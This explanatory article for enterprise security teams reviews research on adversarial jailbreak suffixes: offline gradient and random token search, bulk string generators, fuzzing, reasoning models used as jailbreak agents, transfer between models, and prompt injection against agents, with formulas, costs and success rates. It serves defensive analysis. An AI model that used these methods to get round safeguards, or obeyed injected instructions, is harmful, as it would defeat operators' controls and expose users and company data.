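# Jailbreak strings generated offline on open models, and what they change for enterprise security teams

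## Appended jailbreak strings and the argument about them

An appended jailbreak string is text that someone adds to a request, without changing the request itself, to get a language model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The string is often a jumble of word fragments and punctuation because a program found it by search. Research papers call it an adversarial suffix or trigger. An attacker can run the search on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and then paste the result into a product built on a different model. Companies now offer such products to customers and connect them to internal data, so it matters to their security teams how often the attack works and what it costs.

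### What a chat model receives

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it, including the user's request. Changing the request can therefore shift the probability of every possible answer, even when the change means nothing to a human reader.

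Chat software embeds the user's message in a longer prompt, as Zou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The longer prompt begins with the operator's instructions on how the model should behave, called the system prompt. Next is a marker that opens the user's turn, then the message, then a marker for the start of the answer. The user controls only the message, but the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens.

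A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers add safety training. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model to favour answers that the second model scores highly. The adjusted model's most probable answer to a prohibited request is a refusal. The prohibited answer is now improbable but still possible. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and others that any training that weakens a behaviour without eliminating it leaves prompts that can bring it back. They also observe that most safety training prepares models for tricks that people write by hand.

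A deployed product usually has more protection than the model's own refusals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists safety training as one layer of its safeguards, alongside access controls, monitoring and safety classifiers. The classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. Another layer may therefore still stop a string that gets past the model's refusals.

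An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute the exact probability of any answer to any input and work out which token change would probably raise it most. They can repeat this as often as their hardware allows, and nobody else sees it. An attacker who can only send text to a hosted service gets answers back, usually needs an account, and leaves a record with its operator. Offline search means looking for strings on one's own copy of a model, called the source model. Online search means querying the target system, which is the deployed product with its filters, prompts and tools, and adapting to its replies.

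### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Computer Weekly's *Jailbreaking* gives an enterprise example in which the attacker is an employee who prompts an internal analysis tool to export data without authorisation. Kumari cautions in *Explained* that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean anyone has hacked the company. The damage depends on which data and tools the model can reach.

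In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the system processes, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. The programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration by Johann Rehberger against an early Claude agent that could operate a desktop computer. Rehberger set up a web page with instructions for the agent to download a file and launch it. If an employee asked such an agent to read a web page on an office machine, the agent could run a stranger's program.

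People often confuse the two terms, so Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. His definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, ties prompt injection to the joining of untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt. Taken literally, that would also cover the employee with the analysis tool, because the software joins the employee's message to a company's system prompt. A clearer test is whose instructions the model follows, and whether that person was entitled to give any. People still use the terms loosely. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, groups the two together in its 2025 list for language models.

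Both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model. Willison reports that models cannot dependably tell privileged text from untrusted text, summarising 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the tags that mark which parts of a prompt come from the system and which from the user. An appended string can therefore be used in either attack. A user can type it after their own request, or an outsider can plant it in a document beside a hidden instruction.

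### How a string differs from persuasion

Most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that a few English sentences are typically enough, and that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by writing requests as verse. Kumari describes two of the best-known kinds of jailbreak. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who isn't bound by any rules. In Crescendo, a multi-turn technique that Microsoft described in 2024, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the restricted subject in small steps, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges.

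These methods depend on what the prompt means. Someone has to invent the scenario, and often has to fit it to the request or react to what the model says. An appended string doesn't need to relate to the subject of the request. A universal string works when added to many different requests, and the person who pastes it doesn't need to know why it works. An appended string can therefore be hard to find but trivial to use. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks has separate scores for the skill needed to find an attack and the skill needed to use it.

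Attacks that use appended strings do not always leave the request intact. When their strings failed to get some requests past GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had one author reword those requests, with thirty seconds for each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The added text is not always gibberish either. One string from the same work contained a garbled but recognisable instruction about how the answer should open. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already shown, on older and simpler models, that a search can produce added text that looks natural to people. A defender who looks only for nonsense will therefore miss some of these strings.

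### From altered images to appended text

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f return a wrong label l of their choice, so that f(x + r) = l. The changes were nearly invisible, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Even in this early work, attacks carried over from one model to another, but very unevenly. Among six small networks for reading handwritten digits, images altered to fool one network caused error rates from 2% to 87% on another, depending on the pair. Random noise of comparable strength caused error rates from 0% to about 18%, and on each of the six networks it caused fewer errors than images altered to fool another network, though sometimes only slightly fewer.

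Each of those changes was made for a single image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presented one faint pattern that misled a network on most images and also worked on other networks. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues stopped trying to hide the change. They made a printable sticker that caused a classifier to report a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed on a table beside a banana. They reasoned that attackers may not need to be subtle, because many such systems run without a person checking each input. Their conclusion describes an attack that "could be created offline, and then broadly shared". The sticker had some effect on a third-party phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

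Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same with text. They searched for a short sequence of tokens that could be added to any input and would, on average over a dataset, push a model towards an answer they chose. One target was a family of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did follow, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%, with the largest drop in the model they had left out of the search. A trigger found on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, also made a larger version produce racist text. They also considered how someone could plant text in a web page to make a question-answering system return a false or vulgar answer.

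Their argument for worrying about universal triggers is close to the current one about jailbreak strings. An attacker needs no access to the target during the attack, can find the trigger on their own model, and can pass it to people who could not have found it themselves.

Chat models with safety training held out longer. Shortly before Zou and colleagues published their attack in July 2023, Carlini and others had reported that automatic search did not reliably break these models. Search is harder on text partly because an attacker can change a pixel by any amount but has to replace a token whole. Zou and colleagues suspect it also mattered that earlier work on text mostly aimed to fool classifiers, where adding junk to the input proves little. Their search, guided by the source model's gradients, did work. They reported that strings from small open models also affected ChatGPT, Bard and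 Claude, at very different rates. They had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic beforehand and expected the published examples to stop working. They defended full publication on their project page, saying that the techniques were straightforward and that any dedicated team would have found them.

### The argument and what would defeat it

Tamás Vörös, in *Locking it down*, an account of research at the security company Sophos, puts the worry in enterprise terms. Many companies deploy the same few models with little customisation, so an attacker could work out jailbreaks once and reuse them across many deployments. He compares this to rainbow tables, precomputed lists that let an attacker reverse stored passwords wherever sites protect them in the same way. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

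1. An attacker can find working strings without any contact with the target system.
2. An attacker can produce such strings cheaply and in bulk.
3. The strings work on systems other than the one on which the attacker found them.
4. Using a string takes only the ability to add text to what the target system reads.

The conclusion is that defenders get no warning before an attack and cannot rely on lists of known strings.

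An attacker could not avoid contact with the target if strings from elsewhere failed until they were tuned on the target's own answers. That could happen where the system prompt and filters differ from anything the attacker can rebuild offline. The premise also fails, though less seriously, if the attacker searches offline but can't tell which string works without trying it on the target. In their most successful tests, Zou and colleagues tried up to four strings on each request and stopped at the first success. Every failed attempt reached the target, where somebody could have logged it.

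Bulk production would fail if each string took a lot of computing time or expert labour, or if the strings were so similar that one rule caught them all. Zou and colleagues write on their project page of "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks", but in 2023, at least, that number was mostly extrapolation, because their tests on commercial chatbots used three separately optimised strings and a fourth that joined them together.

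A string transfers when it works on a model or request it was not optimised for. The third premise is false if strings mostly stop working outside the source model, and only partly true if they transfer only between closely related models. Transfer can fail even between near-copies of a model. Vörös took 300 working strings for each of two small open models, then retrained the models so that refusal took a different internal form. Afterwards, 2.75% of the strings still worked on one model and 1.35% on the other. Both models date from 2023, and he did not search for new strings against the retrained models, so this is mainly evidence that reused strings can fail.

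Low transfer also weakens the claim about warning. If each string worked independently with probability p, an attacker would need an average of 1/p attempts, or two at 50% and fifty at 2%. A defender can notice fifty unusual requests. If the strings all fail for the same reason, more attempts will not help.

The fourth premise is false if the target accepts no free text from the attacker, or if it alters or blocks that text before the model reads it. It is also false if a string works only when combined with a reworded request or a preparatory conversation, because the attacker then needs some of the skill the string was supposed to replace.

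Even if all four premises are accepted, they support a narrower conclusion than the argument suggests. Offline search hides the preparation, but the attack still has to pass through the defender's system. "No warning" therefore means no warning before first use, and it holds fully only for an attacker whose first string works. Lists of known strings fail because new, dissimilar strings are easy to generate, not because the search is offline. The argument leaves open whether a defender can recognise a string nobody has seen before, or limit what the model can do once it complies.

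## Finding strings offline and producing them in bulk

The first premise is that an attacker can find a working string without touching the target system. One way to test this is to count the queries the attacker sends to the target before the first real use of the string. The count is zero for an offline search and higher for an online one.

### Attackers who are hard to classify

An attacker who finds a string on an open model and checks it once on the target has not searched strictly offline, but the defender has received only one odd request. If the check is itself a prohibited request and it succeeds, it is simply the first use of the string. If it fails and the attacker tries another string, the target receives another request, and published success rates can hide these extra attempts. When Zou and colleagues allowed up to four strings per request, 46.9% of their requests succeeded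 on GPT-4, compared with 34.5% for their best single string.

Someone who copies a published string does no searching and sends the target nothing beforehand, so the count of earlier queries is zero. The defender could still have known about the string for months and tested it. A count of zero therefore means only that the defender's own logs contained no warning, though other sources may have.

If an attacker practises on a copy of the product, calling the attack "offline" is ambiguous unless the description specifies whose systems received no queries. If the product consists of an open-weight model and openly available filters, the attacker can rebuild it on their own hardware, where nobody else sees the queries. If it is a commercial assistant that any customer can buy, the attacker can open an account and practise there. The search is then offline only for the target company, because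 the queries still appear in the vendor's logs.

### What the search optimises

An attacker with the weights can compute the probability of any answer, but must still choose which answer to make more probable. Zou and colleagues chose the opening of the answer, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request, because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. A complete prohibited answer is a poor target because a model could comply in many different wordings.

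Write r for the request, s for the appended string and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the compliant opening y. The search tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(s; r) = −log p(y | r, s) = −[log p(y₁ | r, s) + log p(y₂ | r, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | r, s, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the source model assigns. The attacker looks for the string that makes the model most likely to begin by agreeing. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 6.9 for an opening with a probability of one in a thousand and about 0.7 for an opening with an even chance.

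A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens, far too many to try. Even changing one token in such a string allows some 300,000 alternatives, and computing the loss for each would take a separate run of the model. Gradients make the search feasible because a single gradient calculation estimates how the loss would change for every possible one-token replacement. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore still has to compute the exact loss for promising replacements, but it can skip nearly all the others.

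A low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that when a low-loss string failed, the first token of the compliant opening was often still improbable, so the model started with a word of refusal and kept refusing. They ran searches for 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open model from Meta. The string with the lowest loss worked for 20% of the requests, but the searches had produced at least one working string for 77% of them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found a different failure in Google's Gemma-7B, which often gave the compliant opening and then immediately refused.

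Such failures do little to slow an offline attacker, who can test candidates on their own copy of the model as often as they like. The first premise is therefore well supported for the source model, but the attacker still doesn't know whether the string will work on someone else's system.

### One string for many requests

To find a universal string, the attacker adds up the losses for many requests, each with its own compliant opening, and minimises the total:

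L(s; r₁) + L(s; r₂) + … + L(s; rₘ)

A string fitted to a single request may succeed by exploiting that request's wording, which doesn't help with the others. To lower the total, a string has to affect something all the requests share, most likely the model's tendency to refuse them. A string that weakens that tendency should also work on requests not used in the search.

Zou and colleagues tested this by optimising one string over 25 requests and trying it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, an open model trained partly on ChatGPT's output, it worked on all 25 and on 98% of the new requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 88% and 84%. The small drop suggests that the string's effect was not specific to the requests used to make it. On Llama it also did better than strings made for one request at a time, which succeeded for 56% of requests. The search method mattered too, as an older one that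 also used gradients produced a universal string that worked on only 35% of the new requests to Llama.

The 84% may not be typical. When Liao and Sun ran the same kind of universal search and tried the result on 30 requests from the same collection, it worked on 93% with Vicuna but only 23% with Llama. They counted an answer as harmful only if both a keyword check and a separate model flagged it, so stricter judging may explain part of the difference. Luck may also explain part of it, because each team tested the result of one particular search. Universal strings exist for both models, but a single run doesn't reliably produce a good one for Llama, which is better defended.

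### The cost of one more string

The second premise concerns cheap production in bulk. A useful definition of a "scalable" attack is that one more string costs little. If building the tools costs F and each string then costs c, n strings cost F + cn. A method can have a large F and still be scalable if c is close to zero.

Liao and Sun set out to lower c. They trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on strings that had worked in earlier searches. Given a request, it produces new strings without a search of its own. It wrote 200 strings for each of 100 requests in about six minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Liao and Sun also timed the older methods on the same 100 requests. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the time per string calculated from their totals.

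| Method | Time for 100 requests | Strings produced | Requests with at least one success | Time per string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each request | 122 hours | 100 | 1% | 73 minutes |
| Universal search, best string only | 6 hours | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| Universal search, 257 strings kept | 6 hours | 257 | 94% | 84 seconds |
| AmpleGCG, 200 strings per request | 6 minutes | 20,000 | 99% | 0.02 seconds |

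The 1% in the first row understates how well the older method works, because Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests on which separate searches had already failed. But the generator took less than a thousandth of the time that separate searches took for the same 100 requests.

Most of the generator's strings failed, however. On average, about 11 of the 200 worked for each request, or one in eighteen. The 257 strings from the universal search were individually more likely to work, with about 30 succeeding per request. The generator is faster and has slightly wider coverage, but an attacker needs a way to find the strings that work. They can do that unseen on their own copy of the model, whereas testing on a hosted target means sending it the failed strings too.

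Bulk production also requires variety. Separate searches had already produced thousands of working strings for some requests, but many were close variants of each other. The generator's strings varied much more in spelling, and none matched any of the 192,000 that the separate searches had sampled. This is a problem for defenders who rely on a list of known strings, but less of a problem for those who check for a property the strings share, such as looking like nonsense.

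The six minutes do not include the time needed to build the generator, and Liao and Sun do not give a total for it. They first ran separate searches for 445 requests, of which they kept 318 as training material. At the speed in the table, 445 searches for a single source model would take about 540 hours on one A100, not counting the time to check the strings and train the generator. Spread over the 20,000 strings in the experiment, the searches add more than a minute and a half per string, so each string takes at least as long to produce as one from the universal search. Spread over a million strings, they add about two seconds each. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the searches would cost around $1,100, which would deter a casual prankster but not a criminal group.

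The production figure also doesn't measure success against current models. Even in 2024, results varied widely by target. With a generator built from four open models, Liao and Sun got prohibited answers from a version of GPT-3.5 for nearly every request they tried. With GPT-4, they succeeded on three of 50 requests using 200 strings for each, and on six using 400. Six successes from as many as 20,000 prompts takes little computing power from the attacker but is very conspicuous to whoever runs the service. These models are also old, so the production figure is better evidence of how easily strings can be made than of how much effort a successful attack takes.

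A faster search can reduce the computation needed, even without a generator. Boreiko and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each attack needed, so that differences in hardware would not distort the comparison. The successful method that needed the fewest operations changes tokens at random and keeps changes that help, without using gradients. Against Llama-2-7B, it needed a median of about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, even with a limit on how improbable the text could look. At its advertised peak speed, an A100 would take about three minutes to find a string for one request, and somewhat longer in practice, compared with over an hour in the earlier work.

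By 2026, AI agents had also begun to improve the search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to improve on the 30 or more published methods, and the agents succeeded. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the agents' best method worked on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, their best method reached 100%, compared with 82% for the best earlier one.

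The agents mostly recombined known ideas, so their results are not evidence that they can invent a new class of attack. They reduce the expert labour needed to work out which combination performs best, though the researchers compared attack success at equal compute, not financial costs. All these attacks required the weights of the target model. The agents used unrelated models to develop the method that beat Meta-SecAlign, but they still had to optimise the strings on Meta-SecAlign itself, so this result shows that the method carries over to a new model, not that the strings do.

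Defenders can automate the same work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve, an existing system in which a language model repeatedly revises the best programs found so far. They used it to find stronger adversarial prompts for their own testing and to design better detectors.

### Searching on the target itself

An attacker who has no suitable source model can work directly on the target. One option is fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program feeds a system many odd inputs and records which ones break it. *Open, Closed and Broken*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied fuzzing to language models. The study took four questions about building weapons, used a program to make 100 versions of each with simple random edits, and sent them all to three chat models and a stand-alone content filter.

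The results varied by model and by question. One open model gave a prohibited answer to between 1 and 4 of every 100 versions, and another to between 20 and 75. A closed commercial model answered between 5 and 16 versions of each of three questions but 90 versions of the fourth, even though the fourth differed mainly in the weapon it named. A company that had tested only one of the first three questions would have badly underestimated its exposure.

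This experiment falls between offline and online search. The program could create all 100 versions before the first query because it needed no replies from the target. But it had no model to sort them on, so an attacker would learn which ones worked only by sending them. The method can also feed the replies into another round of changes, which makes it an ordinary online search.

The filter classified 97 to 99 of every 100 versions as harmless. This result is hard to interpret, because random edits can turn a dangerous question into text that is no longer a request. The chat models' figures are more reliable, because an answer shows that the question was still intelligible. But Unit 42 used a lenient standard, counting any answer with information about an explosive's ingredients as a success. The researchers don't name the models, and they didn't test a complete product with its own filters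 and usage limits. Their employer sells protection against such attacks.

An attacker can also have a second language model converse with the target. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text the target does not see before they reply. For each of 70 harmful goals, each attacking model received the goal and general instructions on persuasion, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, for a total of 25,200 prompts. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

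The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer. It is not the success rate of a given attacker against a given target. The results for individual targets are more useful, although each still combines the attempts of all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer for 90% of the goals, GPT-4o for 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet for about 3% (two goals).

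The choice of attacker also made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 obtained top-scoring answers for 90% of the goals and Qwen3 235B for only 13%, partly because Qwen's messages often revealed its plans to the target. When Hagendorff and colleagues used a non-reasoning model as the attacker in a smaller test, only four of 900 answers got the top score. Asking the targets directly almost never worked. The attackers used ordinary persuasion techniques: flattery in about 85% of their messages, and often a claimed educational or research purpose.

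Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is now cheap and open to non-experts. Their experiment mostly supports this, but a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work, so someone first had to write and test more detailed instructions, which the team has withheld. With such instructions, the person running the attack needs no skill. The targets were models from 2024 and 2025 with only a one-line system prompt, so the jailbreak rates may not hold for a current product with its own filters.

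The two approaches also differ in when the attacker does the work. Persuasion needs no source model or long computation, but each conversation serves only one goal, and the attacker has to start again for the next. The attacker searches for a working prompt on the target itself, so every attempt leaves a record with the target's operator. With a universal string, the attacker does nearly all the work beforehand, then only has to paste the string into each new request, provided it works on that target at all.

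### Which approach works better

On models the attacker can run, recent research favours token search. Boreiko and colleagues made the fairest comparison, testing five attacks on ten open models of up to 13 billion parameters with the same 300 requests. Every attack faced the same protective system prompt and the same limit on how improbable its text could be. Random token search succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 24% for the gradient search from Zou and colleagues, and 19% and 13% for two attacks in which a language model writes or revises the prompt.

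The random search's 82% success rate reflects both the appended string and a fixed template wrapped around each request. The gradient search, which adds only a string, led the better of the two attacks written by a language model by just five points and trailed it on four of the ten models. On Llama 3.1-8B, the gradient search succeeded on 7% of requests, while the random search with its template succeeded on 96%. Much of the random search's advantage may therefore come from combining a search with wording that a person has already refined.

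The comparison also favours searching in two ways. Each search ran on the model it was attacking, so its strings never had to work on another. The rival prompts were written by Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model without the extended reasoning that made such a difference in the persuasion experiments. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to rank their method against others because researchers judge success differently and the models they targeted were never given the original requests. Neither study settles whether token search or persuasion works better against a hosted product. An attacker who can't run the target's model loses the main advantage of token search, while persuasion has at least worked directly on hosted models.

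Attackers can combine these methods. *AB jailbreaking* describes a hybrid in which a language model writes several versions of a request and a search then adds a string to each. On five older open models with 7 billion parameters each, 93% of requests succeeded in at least one version. Only 55.7% of individual versions worked, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who wants to succeed on the first attempt.

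## Whether strings found on one model work on another

A string found offline is useful against another company's product only if it transfers to the model behind that product. Published transfer rates range from zero to more than 80%. The spread comes partly from real differences between models and partly from how researchers counted a success.

### The results from 2023

Zou and colleagues made two strings by searching on two Vicuna models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third by searching on those models and two from another open family, Guanaco. They joined these three strings to make a fourth. They then added the strings to 388 harmful requests that they hadn't used in the search and sent them to five commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

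| Target | Request alone | Best short string | Three strings joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. These roughly match the last column, but a later summary of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, both higher than in the paper's table. In both the table and the summary, GPT-4 complied much less than 84% of the time. The 2.1% is for Claude 2 only, and an earlier Claude model complied with almost half the requests.

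The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four strings worked. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per string and needed only one to comply, so the 66% allows up to 32 answers per request. The "best short string" column also slightly overstates what an attacker choosing offline could expect, because it shows the string that worked best on each target, which the attacker would not know in advance. GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests with no string at all, so the strings added at most 39 percentage points.

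The choice of source models greatly affected the results on Claude 1. The better of the two strings made on Vicuna alone worked for 2.6% of requests, while the string made on Vicuna and Guanaco together worked for 37.6%. On GPT-4, adding Guanaco lowered the rate from 34.5% to 29.1%. An attacker testing only on their own hardware could not have foreseen either change. Zou and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models were more exposed because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

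They also found that a longer search can make transfer worse. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off. They read this as a sign that the string was overfitting to peculiarities of the source models that the targets did not share. A low loss on the source models therefore does not reliably predict success on other models.

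### A stricter test on 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how reliably the same search produces strings that transfer. They used three combinations of source models from the earlier work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models plus both Guanaco models. They made three strings for each combination and tried all nine on 13 open models.

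Meade and colleagues also measured success more strictly. The 2023 method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology, as a success. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, an openly available safety classifier, to classify answers as harmful or not. They then subtracted the success rate for the same requests without a string, to avoid counting harmful answers the model would have given anyway. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones mentioned a bomb. However, they tested the strings on the same 25 requests used in the search, which made the test easier because only the model was new.

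Transfer was still inconsistent. Strings made on Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B, and strings from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them. The strings worked least well on the six models whose developers had used preference comparisons for safety training. On three of those, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean gain was zero. These three models gave no harmful answers to requests of this kind without a string, so a zero gain implies that none of the 225 attempts per model (nine strings on each of 25 requests) produced a harmful answer.

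Meade and colleagues also searched on the six preference-trained models, singly and in three pairs, to test whether strings that defeat a well-defended model work on others. They again found no consistent transfer. Strings from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and strings from the 13B model failed on the 7B model. This part of the study is weaker evidence about transfer, because many of the strings barely worked on the model they came from. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average gain was four percentage points, or one request in 25.

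The two studies are compatible, as Meade and colleagues point out. They reproduced part of the earlier work, including transfer to GPT-3.5 when they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Together, the 2023 and 2024 results show that some strings transfer to some models, but that an ordinary run of the same search usually fails to produce one that works on a well-trained open model. Meade and colleagues do not claim that no such string exists. They tested one search method, with a limit of 24 hours per string, and stronger methods have appeared since, including the random token search that did well in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues.

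They also declined to draw firm conclusions from their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI may have patched the models against known strings and outsiders don't know which filters and system prompts surround them. The same problem affects every transfer test on a closed model, since a string may fail because of the model's training or because of a filter in front of it. A company that accesses the same model through a route with different filters may get a different result.

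### Why some strings transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi and others had found that adding one particular pattern to the activations makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. This pattern is the refusal direction, v:

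v = (average activations for harmful prompts) − (average activations for harmless prompts)

Write a(r) for the activations of a request on its own, a(r, s) for the same request with a string added, and a dot for the product that measures how far a set of activations extends along v. The string's push away from refusal is

push = a(r) · v − a(r, s) · v

The string may also change the activations in directions perpendicular to v, and the size of that change is the orthogonal shift. Suppose refusal lies to the north on a map. A string that moves a request from 8 km north to 3 km north and 4 km east has a push of 5 km and an orthogonal shift of 4 km.

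Ball and colleagues made 10,000 strings on each of four small models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B), 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. They tried each string on the 99 questions it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgments 98.65% of the time in a check.

The push predicted success on all four models and had the largest effect of any measured quantity on three of them. With the other quantities at their average, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 20 to 40 on the other models. Requests that started further along the refusal direction, as measured by a(r) · v, were harder to jailbreak on Qwen, Llama 2 and especially Vicuna. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, raising the chance of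 success on two models and lowering it on the other two.

On every model, similarity in meaning between a question and the one the string was made for explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A defender therefore can't assume that a string made for a question about fraud won't work on a question about weapons.

These are correlations, and calculating the push requires the weights of the model under attack. An attacker who has those weights can simply test the string. The refusal direction helps explain why a string transferred, but nobody can use it to predict which string will work on a closed product.

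Success was also clustered, with some questions vulnerable to many strings and some strings effective on many questions. A few strings failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. Strings made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's strings worked on Llama 3.2. This is not a general rule, because it comes from only one pair of models and Meade and colleagues found no consistent benefit from searching on well-defended models.

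Strings made for a single question can fail on most other questions, even on the model they were made for. In a smaller test by Ball and colleagues with 20 questions, the standard search on Llama 3.2 produced strings that worked in 29 of 2,000 combinations of string and question, or about 1.5%.

Ball and colleagues compared strings, while Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. The prompt counts as successful if its best score is at least 0.5, a generous standard that is appropriate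 for an attacker who can ask repeatedly.

To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they noted which 100 others had the closest activations in each model, and then calculated the overlap:

similarity = (neighbouring pairs that occur in both models) / (neighbouring pairs that occur in either model)

Two models score high if they group the same prompts together. All the prompts are harmless, so the score does not depend on how either model refuses.

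The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed a strong link, but no highly similar pair showed a weak one, and the pattern was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Between similar models, the prompts that work on the target tend to be those that were strongest on the source, so an attacker can use the source results to decide what to try first. Those results don't predict how many prompts will work, since two similar models could both resist nearly everything. The 33 techniques also include role-play, encodings and translation, so the finding may not hold to the same degree for appended strings alone.

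The two explanations fit together. If a string works by moving a request's activations away from refusal in the source model, it is likely to have a similar effect on a model that organises its activations in much the same way. This would account for both the strong transfer Zou and colleagues saw between Vicuna models and the overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) also attributes the limited transfer of jailbreak prompts to overfitting to the source model.

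### Newer targets

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which tested prompt injection against AI agents in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. In the string-based attack, a search optimises the text on either side of the planted instruction. Software then checks whether the agent carried out that instruction, for example by sending an email, so nobody has to judge an answer. The test covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

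On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the string-based attack succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, and an attack in which a language model wrote and revised the injection succeeded in 45.2%. Attacks optimised on that model succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These last rates were low even though Hofer and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the agent's tools and prompt format. An attacking model that could query GPT-5 and adapt to its answers did better than the transferred attacks, succeeding about 5% of the time.

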